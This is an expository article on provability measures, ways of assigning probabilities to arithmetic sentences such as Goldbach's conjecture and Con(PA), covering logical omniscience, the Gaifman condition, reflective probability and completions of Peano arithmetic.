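# Provability measures: putting numbers on mathematical sentences that nobody has yet proved

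## What it means to put a number on an unproved sentence

A provability measure is a rule that gives each sentence of a formal mathematical theory a value between 0 and 1, based on what the theory proves or refutes, how likely a proof is, or how near a proof is. The sentence's truth affects the value only to the extent that truth and provability coincide. The subject draws on mathematical logic, which studies what follows from given axioms, and probability theory, which supplies the usual rules for degrees of belief. The term has no standard definition. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have built quite different measures of this kind, mostly under other names, and "provability measure" here covers all of them.

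Mathematicians often put rough odds on unproved statements. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of a very large number N. Before anyone has checked N for divisors, a reasonable guess at its chance of being prime is about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10¹⁰⁰. Ordinary probability theory does not allow such a guess, even though N is either prime or not and a long enough calculation would determine which.

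### Sentences, theories and proofs

In logic, a sentence is a statement in a formal language with no free variables. "Some number is even" is a sentence, but "x is even" is not, because x is unspecified. A theory, written T, is a list of axioms that a computer can check, together with the rules of logic. The running example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication. Its axioms give the rules for these symbols and include induction, the principle that if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction amounts to infinitely many axioms, one for each property that the language can express, but a program can still check whether a given statement is one of them.

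A proof in T is a finite sequence of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Proofs can therefore be checked mechanically (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*). A sentence is provable, or a theorem of T, if T proves it; refutable if T proves its negation; and independent if T proves neither. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and complete if it leaves no sentence independent. Inconsistent theories are of no use here because, by elementary logic, they prove every sentence.

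Suppose someone went through all the sentences that T leaves open and accepted or rejected each one without contradiction. The result would be a completion of T, a consistent extension that settles every sentence. Different choices lead to different completions.

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, states that any consistent theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some sentence independent. Adding that sentence as an axiom does not make the theory complete, because the theorem also applies to the enlarged theory. So although PA has completions, none of them is a theory in the sense above, because none has a list of axioms that a program could check.

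A program can list the theorems of PA by going through all finite strings of symbols in order of length, checking whether each string is a proof, and printing the last line of every string that is. Every theorem eventually appears on the list. But no program can correctly determine, for every sentence and in finitely many steps, whether that sentence is a theorem. The list can't show that a sentence is not a theorem, because a sentence that has not appeared yet may still appear.

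If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, no program can decide which sentences are its theorems. Suppose a program could. PA is strong enough to represent the workings of any such program, so there would be a formula B for which PA proves B(A) whenever A is a theorem, and proves not-B(A) whenever A is not. (Strictly, B applies to a code number for A.) Gödel's technique then produces a sentence G for which PA proves "G if and only if not-B(G)". If G is a theorem, PA proves B(G), but from G it also proves not-B(G), which contradicts PA's consistency. If G is not a theorem, PA proves not-B(G), and from that it proves G, so G is a theorem after all, which is also a contradiction.

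### Three grades of computability

The difference between listing and deciding limits how well a program can access a measure's values. We will refer repeatedly to three grades of access.

A measure is computable if a program can calculate its value for any sentence to any stated accuracy. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) defines this as a program that, for every sentence and every n, returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the measure's value. A rule that gives a sentence of k symbols the value 1/√k is computable but useless.

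A measure is computable from below if a program gives rising lower bounds that converge to the value. One example is the rule that gives every theorem of PA the value 1 and every other sentence 0. For a given sentence, the program outputs 0 while it lists the theorems of PA, and changes the output to 1 if the sentence appears. A user can never conclude from the output alone that a 0 is final.

A measure is computable in the limit if a program gives guesses that converge to the value, though the error at any stage is unknown. Suppose a measure gives theorems the value 1, refutable sentences 0 and independent sentences ½. The program starts at ½ and moves to 1 if it finds a proof of the sentence, or to 0 if it finds a proof of the negation. It changes its output at most once, but while the output is ½, we cannot tell from the run so far whether it will stay there for ever or change to 1 or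 0 at the next step. As Mercier and colleagues point out, when a value is computable only in the limit, we don't even know whether the current guess is too high or too low.

### Three sentences to try a measure on

The first of the three examples used throughout is the sentence "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 7". Methods for computing digits of π are well known, but nobody has enough computing power to reach this one. A finished calculation could be written out as a proof in PA of either the sentence or its negation, so PA proves one of the two, but no one knows which. Most people would put the chance that the sentence is true at 1 in 10. Yuan notes that this is odd, because the digit is not random and mathematicians have not even proved that the ten digits appear equally often in π in the long run.

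Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, and PA can refute the conjecture by checking the finitely many pairs of numbers that add up to it. If the conjecture is true, PA may prove it, or it may be independent of PA. Showing that the conjecture is independent of PA would therefore show that it is true, because PA could refute it if it were false.

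The last case is the consistency of PA, written Con(PA). Gödel's coding of proofs as numbers turns "PA is consistent" into a sentence of arithmetic, roughly "no number codes a proof in PA of 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, this sentence is true, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove it. PA cannot refute it either, so long as PA proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number that passes such-and-such a check". Gerhard Gentzen nevertheless proved Con(PA) in 1936, using transfinite induction up to the ordinal ε₀, an extended principle of induction that goes beyond what PA can prove. Con(PA) is therefore unprovable only relative to PA, and "independent" likewise always means independent of a particular theory.

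### How the probability axioms force logical omniscience

The obvious way to put numbers on sentences is to carry over the axioms of probability. Mercier and colleagues do so with two conditions on a function P from sentences to values between 0 and 1:

- If T proves A, then P(A) = 1.
- If T proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

A function P is a coherent probability function for T if it gives every theorem of T the value 1 and is additive over sentences that cannot both be true. Mercier and colleagues prefer the term "deductively closed". The condition on theorems is easy to meet by itself, since a function that gives every sentence the value 1 satisfies it, but additivity rules that function out. A sentence and its negation cannot both be true, and T proves that one or the other holds, so P(A) + P(not-A) = 1. Every refutable sentence must therefore get 0,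 because its negation is a theorem.

The requirement that every theorem of PA have the value 1 follows from the arithmetic of probability once each axiom of PA has the value 1. Yuan starts from three conditions that look weaker than that requirement: a trivial logical truth has the value 1, logically equivalent sentences have equal values, and P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not-B). Suppose also that each axiom of PA has the value 1, and let C be any theorem of PA. Its proof is finite, so it uses finitely many axioms. Let A be the conjunction of those axioms. Since each of them has the value 1, A also has the value 1 by the third condition. The sentence "A and not-C" is a contradiction and has the value 0, so P(A and C) = P(A) = 1. Since P(C) cannot be smaller than P(A and C), P(C) = 1.

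This derivation does not depend on the length of the proof, so a theorem that nobody has ever suspected, and whose shortest proof would fill every library on earth, must get the same value as 1 + 1 = 2. The assumption that a reasoner already gives every theorem the value 1 is called logical omniscience. People ordinarily have logical uncertainty instead, which means they are uncertain about what follows from things they already accept.

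PA proves or refutes the sentence about the digit of π, so its value must be 1 or 0 and cannot be 1/10. Goldbach's conjecture already has the value 0 if it is false, and 1 if PA can prove it. The axioms leave the value open only for independent sentences such as Con(PA), which can have any value from 0 to 1. Yuan notes that a coherent reasoner can start out unsure of Con(PA), come to accept it and revise other values accordingly. Such a reasoner can learn new axioms but not theorems, because every theorem already has the value 1.

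Giving the digit its probability of 1/10 while keeping the other rules makes absurd sentences probable. *Logical Uncertainty*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, shows this with the question of whether a remote digit of π is odd. Suppose "odd" and "even" each have probability ½. One of the two is refutable, and a refutable sentence implies everything, including that the person betting on the digit will win a billion dollars. Under the usual rules, a sentence is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so winning the billion dollars has a probability of at least ½, and so does 0 = 1. Avoiding this requires dropping some of the rules about implication, and a large part of the literature on logical uncertainty is about which ones to drop.

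Coherence also rules out some sensible reasoning. In a comment beneath Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield imagines someone who has worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend then points out that when the height is set to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. If the chance that the formula was wrong and still passed this test was 10%, Bayes' rule raises confidence in it to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. A coherent reasoner could not have started with these probabilities. It is a mathematical fact that the formula passes the test, so this had probability 1 before the friend spoke, and the formula's correctness already had probability 1 or 0.

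Mercier and colleagues point out that, for arithmetic, no program can compute a function that meets the two conditions. This is a stronger objection than the familiar one that omniscience is unrealistic.

### Savage's challenge

Leonard Savage, a statistician and a founder of the modern theory of personal probability, recognized that to comply fully with his own theory, someone who had to risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could make "allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether that would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking, discussing this passage, called the problem "entirely general". A juror or an engineer who has all the relevant facts but has not yet worked out what follows from them is in the same position as the bettor.

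In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) restate the challenge as how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn merely by thinking or computing. One reply, they say, relaxes the requirement that anyone who assigns values to some sentences must also assign them to every logical combination of those sentences. They propose instead to accept that people's values for mathematical claims will break the axioms of probability, and to use the rate of incoherence as a guide.

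Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety that looks for the mathematical principles behind reliable reasoning and decision-making, approached the problem through computer programs. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner may know exactly which machine is in the box and still be unable to work out where the ball will land. An agent that plans ahead is in this position whenever it has to predict the output of a program it lacks the resources to run, and a sentence of PA can express the prediction.

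### Additive, non-additive and search-based measures

The constructions that people have proposed fall into three rough families, according to what they do with the two conditions above.

Additive measures keep the rule that the value of a disjunction of incompatible sentences is the sum of their values. The best-known kind is a probability distribution over completions of T, where the value of a sentence is the chance that a randomly drawn completion contains it. The rule that gave theorems 1, refutable sentences 0 and independent sentences ½ is not additive, even though the values of a sentence and its negation always sum to 1. If G is independent of PA, and H is independent of PA with G added as an axiom, then "G and H", "G and not-H" and "not-G" are mutually exclusive, PA proves that one of them holds, and each is independent of PA. The rule therefore gives them values that sum to 1½,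 when additivity requires a sum of 1.

Non-additive measures do not require the values of a sentence and its negation to add up to 1. In a belief function, the sum may be less than 1, and the shortfall represents what the theory leaves open. The simplest such rule gives 1 to theorems and 0 to every other sentence. Con(PA) and its negation both get 0, so the shortfall is 1. PA does settle the sentence about the digit of π, so this rule gives it 1 or 0, just as the probability axioms do, and does not help a person who cannot run the calculation.

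Search-based measures score a sentence by what a search for proofs has found within some budget of time or memory, or by the length of the shortest proof. After a day's search, a sentence about a distant digit of pi and its negation may have the same score, though one of them is a theorem. The score may also change as the search continues, whereas a coherent probability function changes only when an axiom is added. Logical induction, a method from 2016, treats the values as market prices and revises them as a program lists more theorems. It is partly a search-based measure and partly an additive one, since its prices become additive in the long run.

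## Choosing what the number measures: truth, provability or a proof within reach

Anyone building a measure first has to decide what a value such as 0.8 means. It could be the chance that the sentence is true, the total weight of the completions of T that contain it, or the chance that a proof exists within some length limit. On all three readings, 1 + 1 = 2 has the value 1. The readings differ for sentences that T leaves open, and for sentences that T settles only by proofs too long to write out.

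### Values that follow truth

Most people who wonder how likely Goldbach's conjecture is want to know whether it is true, and don't much care whether PA in particular can prove it. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir developed a theory of such values in 1982. Their language contains the symbols of arithmetic and some extra "empirical" symbols, such as a predicate H where H(n) means "toss n of this coin lands heads". The arithmetical symbols always keep their usual meaning, in which the numbers are exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on (logicians call this the standard model). Only the meaning of the empirical symbols may vary. As Mercier and colleagues present them, the axioms for a function P from sentences to values between 0 and 1 are:

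- If A is true under every permitted interpretation, then P(A) = 1.
- If no permitted interpretation makes both A and B true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).
- The value of "some number has property F" is the limit, as n grows, of the value of "one of the numbers up to n has F".

The last axiom is the Gaifman condition. It also implies that the value of "every number has F" is the limit, as n grows, of the values of "all the numbers up to n have F".

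The Gaifman condition allows examples to confirm a general law. Let A be "every toss lands heads" and let Aₙ be "the first n tosses land heads", and suppose P(A) is above 0. Because A implies Aₙ, the probability of A given Aₙ is P(A)/P(Aₙ). Under the Gaifman condition, P(Aₙ) falls towards P(A), so the ratio approaches 1 as the run of heads gets longer. Without the condition, P(Aₙ) could level off at 0.5 while P(A) was 0.1, and then no run of heads would raise confidence in A above 0.2.

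Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, adopt the Gaifman condition largely for this reason. They work in higher-order logic, which can generalise over properties and functions as well as individuals, and ask what values the other sentences should get when the values of some are given. If several answers fit the given values, they choose the one that adds the least information, using minimum relative entropy. They also want a reasoner to avoid assigning 0 to anything possible, since no evidence can raise a prior of 0.

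In its strong form, that second wish is for a non-dogmatic function, one that gives a value above 0 to every sentence that has a model (an interpretation that makes it true). Hutter and colleagues show that the strong form is inconsistent with the Gaifman condition, and they construct functions that combine the condition with a weaker form. For an example of the conflict, suppose PA is consistent. Then PA cannot prove Con(PA), so the negation of Con(PA) is true in some model of PA, and a non-dogmatic function must give it a value above 0. But the negation amounts to "some number codes a proof of 0 = 1", and for every n, PA can prove that no number up to n codes such a proof. The sentence "some number up to n codes a proof of 0 = 1" therefore has the value 0 for every n, and the Gaifman condition gives the limit of these values, 0, to the negation of Con(PA).

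### The collapse into truth

Gaifman and Snir's first axiom gives every truth of arithmetic the value 1. They accepted this because they cared about uncertainty over the empirical symbols and wanted arithmetic only as background. Weakening the axiom so that only the theorems of PA must have the value 1 does not help someone interested in arithmetic itself. Mercier and colleagues show that if the function still satisfies additivity and the Gaifman condition, it gives 1 to every true sentence of pure arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

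The proof goes from simple sentences to complicated ones. PA can prove or disprove any sentence that needs only a finite check, such as "some even number between 4 and 1,000 is not the sum of two primes", so these sentences already have their truth values.

The next case is sentences with one unlimited search, such as "some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes". If such a number exists, PA can verify it, and the sentence has the value 1. If none exists, every finite version of the sentence has the value 0, and by the Gaifman condition so does the whole sentence. Goldbach's conjecture is the negation of this sentence, so by additivity it has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, whether or not PA can prove it.

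The same step then applies to sentences that put one search inside another. The twin prime conjecture, that above every number n there is a pair of primes differing by 2, is an example. For each particular n, "there is such a pair above n" has its truth value by the previous step. Another use of the Gaifman condition gives the truth value of "for some n there is no such pair above n", and additivity then gives the truth value of the conjecture. Every arithmetical sentence is logically equivalent to one with some finite number of such layers, so repeating the step reaches all of them. (The preprint prints a product in place of the sum in this theorem's additivity condition, but the proof needs the sum.)

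No program can compute the function P. In 1936 Alfred Tarski published a proof that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the code numbers of the true arithmetical sentences. If there were such a formula, True, then Gödel's technique would produce a sentence L that is true if and only if True does not hold of L's code number, a contradiction. A formula that defined P would give us such a formula, namely "the sentence with code number n has value 1", so no arithmetical formula can define P. Arithmetical formulas can define every function that is computable in the limit, and every function reached by taking limits of such functions any fixed number of times, so P is not one of these functions.

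Gaifman and Snir knew about this obstacle, so they called a function definable if a formula defines its values on the simplest empirical sentences, those built from statements like H(7) with "and", "or" and "not", because those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that the definable part then contains no information about arithmetic, which was the reason for having a rich language. Limiting the number of layers also partly avoids the obstacle, since PA can define truth for sentences with at most a fixed number of them. But for the values to be computable, the limit would have to exclude every unlimited search, and therefore Goldbach's conjecture and Con(PA).

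Someone constructing a measure can also impose the Gaifman condition without noticing. Mercier and colleagues prove that it follows from the other two axioms whenever every individual in every permitted interpretation has a name in the language. This is a natural assumption if the individuals are swans observed one after another, because "all swans are white" then amounts to "the first is white, the second is white" and so on. In arithmetic, the same assumption excludes every model of PA except the standard one. Anyone who builds a measure by spreading weight over models should therefore check whether the models may contain unnamed individuals.

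### Trying to learn general truths from examples

A less ambitious plan uses a program that revises its values as it runs, and requires only that the values converge to 1 on every true sentence of the form "for all n, n passes a given check". Goldbach's conjecture and Con(PA) both have this form. If such a sentence is true, every number passes, and it seems reasonable for confidence to grow after thousands of successful checks.

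Will Sawin and Abram Demski found a drawback to this in July 2013, at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies the mathematics behind AI safety. Their theorem, whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2014), concerns true sentences of the form "for every n there is an m such that n and m pass a check", the form of the twin prime conjecture. If a computable process converges to 1 on all the true "for all n" sentences and its values meet some plausible coherence conditions, then it gives arbitrarily low values in the limit to some short true sentences of the "for every n there is an m" form.

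When the limiting values form a coherent probability function, a self-referential sentence shows how this happens. Gödel's technique produces a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "for every k above 0, there is a stage later than k at which the program's value for D is below 1/k". That statement has the form "for every n there is an m", because anyone can check the value at a given stage by running the program that far.

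Suppose D is false. Then there is some k for which the value of D is at least 1/k at every stage later than k. For that k, this statement is a true "for all" sentence, so its value converges to 1. But the statement implies that D is false, so by coherence the value of D converges to 0, which contradicts its staying at or above 1/k. So D is true. The values of D therefore fall below every 1/k at later and later stages, and since they converge, they converge to 0.

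The program thus ends up certain that a true sentence is false. If PA proves only truths, it cannot refute D, so the limiting function also fails to be non-dogmatic. A builder who wants the values to converge must accept either this kind of error or a process that fails to become certain of some true "for all" sentences, however many examples it checks.

### Values that follow provability in T

Coherent probability functions take the second approach. They must assign 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every disprovable one, but whoever builds the function determines the other values by choosing how much weight each completion of the theory gets. In return, the values are somewhat easier to approximate, since some coherent functions for PA are computable in the limit, though none is computable.

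The value of an independent sentence then depends heavily on the builder's choice. A coherent function for PA may give Con(PA) the value 0.999 or 0.001, and nothing that PA proves will ever count against either number. Checking that no number up to a billion codes a proof of 0 = 1 does not help, because that result is a theorem of PA and already has the value 1. But a reasoner who had treated evidence from outside PA, such as Gentzen's proof or expert opinion, as an uncertain observation could update on it by Bayes' rule.

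Under a function of this kind, "PA proves A" is a different sentence from A and has its own value, so the value of A is not the chance that A is provable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Provability Logic* explains how to write "PA proves A" in arithmetic as Prov(A), the sentence "some number codes a correct proof in PA of the sentence with A's code number".

A non-dogmatic coherent function for PA can give Con(PA) the value 0.9. It gives 0 = 1 the value 0, because PA refutes that sentence. But it gives Prov(0 = 1), which states that PA proves 0 = 1, the value 0.1, because Prov(0 = 1) is the negation of Con(PA). Every non-dogmatic function must give Prov(0 = 1) a positive value, since PA cannot refute it. The 0.1 belongs to completions of PA whose models contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. One of those extra objects passes PA's test for coding a proof of 0 =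 1, but it does not correspond to any finite list of lines that a person could read.

An inconsistent theory proves everything, and PA can prove this fact about itself, so Prov(0 = 1) implies Prov(A) for every sentence A. Since Prov(0 = 1) has the value 0.1, no sentence can have a provability value below 0.1, even one that PA refutes in a single line. PA also proves a version of Gödel's second theorem, which says that PA proves Con(PA) only if PA is inconsistent. So Prov(Con(PA)) has the value 0.1 while Con(PA) has the value 0.9, and raising one lowers the other by the same amount.

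The gap is quite general, because Löb's theorem states that PA proves "if PA proves A, then A" only when PA proves A. So for every sentence A that is not a theorem, PA cannot rule out the combination "PA proves A, and A is false", and a non-dogmatic function must give that combination a value above 0. Neither P(A) nor P(Prov(A)) reliably indicates whether a search for a proof could succeed, since P(A) may be high for an unprovable sentence and P(Prov(A)) includes the weight of "proofs" that nobody could ever find.

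### How a probability function can nearly describe itself

PA can express provability, so could a theory also contain a symbol for the probability function on its own sentences? Tarski's theorem rules out the equivalent symbol for truth. The standard ways around the theorem either use a tower of languages, each containing the truth predicate of the one below, or leave some sentences undefined, meaning neither true nor false. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed using probabilities instead. In the excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they complain that the second approach leaves many ordinary sentences about self-reference undefined along with the paradoxical ones.

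Their motive came from AI. Yudkowsky explains in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that a mathematical system can prove only weaker systems sound. Under the most obvious design, if each AI system insisted on proving its successor's reasoning sound, each generation would therefore have to use a weaker system than the last.

Suppose the language has a symbol for the function P, so that "P(A) is between a and b" is itself a sentence with a value. An exact match between the symbol and the function would require, for all fractions a and b:

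a < P(A) < b if and only if P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

No coherent function satisfies this. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows why, using a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) is below 1, then "P(G) < 1" must have the value 1, and so must G. If P(G) equals 1, then "P(G) < 1" also has the value 1, and the exact rule makes P(G) smaller than 1.

Christiano and his co-authors keep only one direction, the reflection principle:

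if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

The function now assigns 1 to every correct statement that places a value strictly inside an interval, however narrow, but it may assign less than 1 to true statements about exact values and more than 0 to false ones. Yudkowsky's example is the sentence "you assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If the sentence's value were below 0.3, the function would assign 1 to that fact and therefore to the sentence, which is a contradiction. If the value were above 0.3, the function would assign 1 to that fact and therefore 0 to the sentence, which is also a contradiction. So the value is exactly 0.3. The function assigns 1 to "my value for this lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001", but only 0.3 to "my value for this is below 0.3".

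The proof that such functions exist starts from the coherent functions, in the language with the extra symbol, that give every theorem of T the value 1. For each such function Q, it lists all the correct statements "a < Q(A) < b", replaces Q with the symbol P, and collects the coherent functions that give everything on the list the value 1. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some function belongs to its own collection, and that function satisfies the reflection principle. The proof gives no method for computing it.

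One reader of the announcement quickly pointed out that the theorem, as drafted, covered only sentences without the new symbol, so a function with only the values 0 and 1 would satisfy it trivially. The authors replied that this was a misprint and that their proof covered the larger language, where a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 0.5" can have neither value. Another reader worried that the rule was too weak because it worked in only one direction. The reply was that it also works in reverse with slightly looser limits: if "P(A) lies between a and b, ends included" has any value above 0, then P(A) does lie in that range. Exact comparison remains out of reach. One author compared this to programming, where he never relies on exact comparisons of decimal numbers.

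The *Walkthrough* reports that a function that satisfies the reflection principle cannot give the value 1 to the general statement that it does so. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* states a stronger impossibility result in its title, where the "inner" principle is a version of reflection stated in the function's own language. *How to express self-referential probability* proposes phrasing such principles with a truth predicate, along the lines of Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which paradoxical sentences have no truth value.

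Reflection also conflicts with the goal of following truth. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that a coherent function satisfying the principle for PA must give no weight to completions in which the numbers are the ordinary ones and the new symbol stands for a genuine function. The proof uses the sentence G from above. Under reflection, the function assigns 1 to G and therefore to "P(G) < 1". It also assigns 1 to the statements that P(G) exceeds 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. With probability 1, a randomly drawn completion contains all these statements, which can hold together only if P(G) falls short of 1 by an amount smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. No such amount exists in a model with only the ordinary numbers.

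### A proof within a stated budget

Some people who work on logical uncertainty think a measure should not try to cover all sentences. They restrict the term "logical uncertainty" to questions that a known procedure would settle if the person asking had enough time and memory to run it, such as the sentence about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. No known procedure is sure to settle Goldbach's conjecture, and they call doubt about it "mathematical uncertainty", because the doubt is about what is true rather than how a known calculation will come out.

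Their main argument is that a bet on the digit of π has a definite outcome, which a large enough computer could establish, whereas a bet on an independent sentence may never be settled, leaving no result to check its probability against. Goldbach's conjecture is in between. A bet against it pays out if somebody finds a counterexample, but a bet on it might never be settled.

On this view, practical questions are nearly always checkable. An eavesdropper who has intercepted a coded message could in principle try every key. A cipher designer needs to know whether a program of some limited size can break keys of the lengths now in use, and an enormous finite search would answer that. The designer may instead ask whether any efficient attack exists for arbitrarily long keys, which PA might not settle, but doesn't need that answer. A further part of the argument is that physics appears to be computable,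 so whenever ignorance of mathematics leaves us unsure what will happen in the world, some calculation would remove the doubt.

Any sentence can be turned into a checkable claim with a limit on proof length. Let Provₙ(A) be the sentence "A has a proof in PA of at most n symbols". A program can settle it by going through all strings of that length or less, so PA proves either Provₙ(A) or its negation. This removes the trouble with 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, PA refutes Provₙ(0 = 1) for every particular n, and a coherent function gives it the value 0 at every budget, even if it gives 0.1 to the version with no limit. (The jump from 0 to 0.1 is the Gaifman condition failing.)

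But a coherent function is logically omniscient, so it is of no practical use for claims about proofs of limited length. Checking every possible proof is infeasible, since an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10¹³⁰¹ strings of length 1,000. A useful measure has to estimate the result with far less work, so its builder must set two limits, one on the length of proof that the claim is about and one on the computing time for the estimate. The impossibility result for computable coherent functions does not rule this out, because a program could always finish the check given enough time. Guarantees about how good the estimates are at a given stage may therefore be possible, although no such guarantee can cover all sentences of arithmetic.

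The obvious objection to considering only checkable claims is that general facts help with particular calculations. Suppose a program counts the possible orders of 100 objects one at a time, and someone wants the first digit of the total. The count would never finish in practice, but anyone who knows that n objects have n! orders can compute 100! and find almost at once that the first digit is 9. No procedure can check every case of that general fact, so a reasoner who ignored such facts would do worse than one who used them. Defenders of the restriction reply that the claim for 100 objects is checkable, and that everyone knows this before anyone has counted.

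I think that reply misses part of the point, because the saving comes from trusting the general rule before checking the case. A better answer is that a program could use rough estimates of the truth of general statements to guess which short proofs exist, while its users judge it only on the guesses. The estimates need not obey the probability axioms, but somebody still has to work out how to form them, and that may bring back the problem of assigning probabilities to truth.

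### The three example sentences under each choice

The entries below assume that PA proves only truths. Under provability, each value is the one a coherent function assigns to the sentence itself, not to "PA proves it". Under the last heading, each value estimates the chance that a proof of at most n symbols exists.

| Sentence | Truth | Provability in PA | A proof of at most n symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
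| The 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 7 | 1 or 0, but nobody knows which | The same value as under truth | About 1/10 if n is large enough to write out the calculation; near 0 if n is far too small and no shortcut is in sight |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 1 or 0, but nobody knows which | 0 if it is false, 1 if PA proves it, and otherwise any value from 0 to 1 | Depends on the evidence so far, and should not fall as n increases |
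| Con(PA) | 1 | Any value from 0 to 1; strictly between them if the function is non-dogmatic | 0 for every n, by Gödel's second theorem |

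## Giving every theorem the value one

A coherent function gives every theorem of T the value 1, and if T proves two sentences incompatible, it gives their disjunction the sum of their values. Coherent functions are easier to build than these two conditions suggest, because each function amounts to a way of distributing a total weight of 1 over the completions of T.

### Weights on completions

Suppose a language has only two basic sentences, A and B, and a theory has the single axiom "A implies B". Each completion of the theory contains either A or not-A, and either B or not-B. The axiom rules out A with not-B, which leaves three completions: one with A and B, one with not-A and B, and one with not-A and not-B. If the completions have weights that sum to 1, we can define the value of a sentence as the total weight of the completions that contain it. With equal weights, A has the value 1/3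 and B has the value 2/3.

Any other weights would also give a coherent function. Theorems get the value 1 because they belong to every completion. A completion contains "this or that" exactly when it contains at least one of the two sentences. If the theory proves the two incompatible, no completion contains both, so the value of "this or that" is the sum of their values.

The same reasoning works for PA, although PA has uncountably many completions. A single completion may therefore have weight 0, just as any particular infinite sequence of coin tosses has probability 0. We instead assign weights to sets of completions, such as the set of completions that contain Con(PA).

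*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) credits Gaifman with proving in 1964 the converse, that every coherent function comes from some weighting of completions. For a coherent function P, the set of completions containing a sentence S gets the weight P(S). The second condition makes these weights add over any finite number of separate sets, but a probability measure must also add over infinitely many.

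Mercier and colleagues fill this gap with the compactness theorem of first-order logic. Suppose there is an infinite list of sentences that no completion contains in full. Then T together with the list is inconsistent, and a proof of the contradiction uses only finitely many sentences from the list. T refutes the conjunction of those sentences, so P gives it the value 0. Longer conjunctions that include them also get 0, so no weight is lost in the limit, and a standard theorem of measure theory extends the weights to all the sets that a probability measure needs.

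The *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* gives a more concrete construction, using P to build a random theory. The construction goes through all the sentences in order and accepts each one with its conditional probability given the earlier decisions. The resulting completion contains S with probability P(S).

### Building a completion one sentence at a time

To construct a coherent function for PA, a builder therefore needs at least one completion of PA. Mercier and colleagues use a method that Solomon Feferman carried out inside PA in 1960:

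1. List all the sentences of the language as S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on.
2. Start with the theorems of PA.
3. Take the next sentence on the list. Accept it, unless the sentences accepted so far refute it; in that case, accept its negation.
4. Repeat step 3 for ever.

If PA is consistent, the collection stays consistent. Adding a sentence that the collection does not refute cannot produce a contradiction, and neither can adding the negation of a sentence it does refute, because the collection already proves that negation. The procedure eventually reaches every sentence, so the result is a completion of PA. The function that gives 1 to every sentence in the completion and 0 to every other sentence is coherent.

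The order of the list determines the values of independent sentences. If Con(PA) comes first, the procedure accepts it, because PA does not refute it. If the negation of Con(PA) comes first, the procedure accepts the negation instead, and Con(PA) gets the value 0.

Step 3 requires an unlimited search because a refutation can be any length. A program can still follow the procedure in stages, basing its decisions at stage t only on refutations of at most t symbols. If it later finds a refutation of a sentence it had accepted, it accepts the negation instead and redoes every later decision on the list.

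The decision about S₁ can change at most once. While it stays fixed, the decision about S₂ can change at most once, and so on. The first n decisions together can therefore change at most 2ⁿ − 1 times, so every decision eventually settles and the function is computable in the limit. But the bound for the first ten sentences is 1,023 changes, and a user watching the program will not usually know which change was the last.

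Mercier and colleagues call this function "rather unsatisfying", because a function with only the values 0 and 1 cannot be updated with new information. Conditioning on a sentence with the value 1 changes nothing, and Bayes' rule does not apply to a sentence with the value 0. They therefore combine several completions. In a language with the coin-toss predicate H, for example, they start the procedure once from PA plus "H(1) and H(2)", once from PA plus "H(1) and not-H(2)", and so on, with as many starting points as they like. They then give the resulting completions fractional weights that add up to 1.

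If the completions from those two starting points each have weight 1/2, H(1) has the value 1 and H(2) has the value 1/2. Observing the second toss moves H(2) to 1 or 0. (A footnote in the preprint suggests equal weights of 1/m for m + 1 completions, but these would add up to more than 1, so the weight should be 1/(m + 1).) The same method works for arithmetic. If a completion that contains Con(PA) has weight 0.9 and one that contains its negation has weight 0.1, Con(PA) has the value 0.9.

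A mixture of finitely many completions is still dogmatic. Each surprising observation eliminates at least one completion, and after enough of them only one remains, so learning stops. A mixture of infinitely many completions avoids this problem. The n-th completion is produced by moving Sₙ to the front of the list and running the procedure. It gets weight 2⁻ⁿ, so the weights add up to 1. Unless PA refutes Sₙ, the n-th completion contains it, so Sₙ has value at least 2⁻ⁿ. The mixture is also computable in the limit, since a program that stops after the first n completions leaves out only 2⁻ⁿ of the weight.

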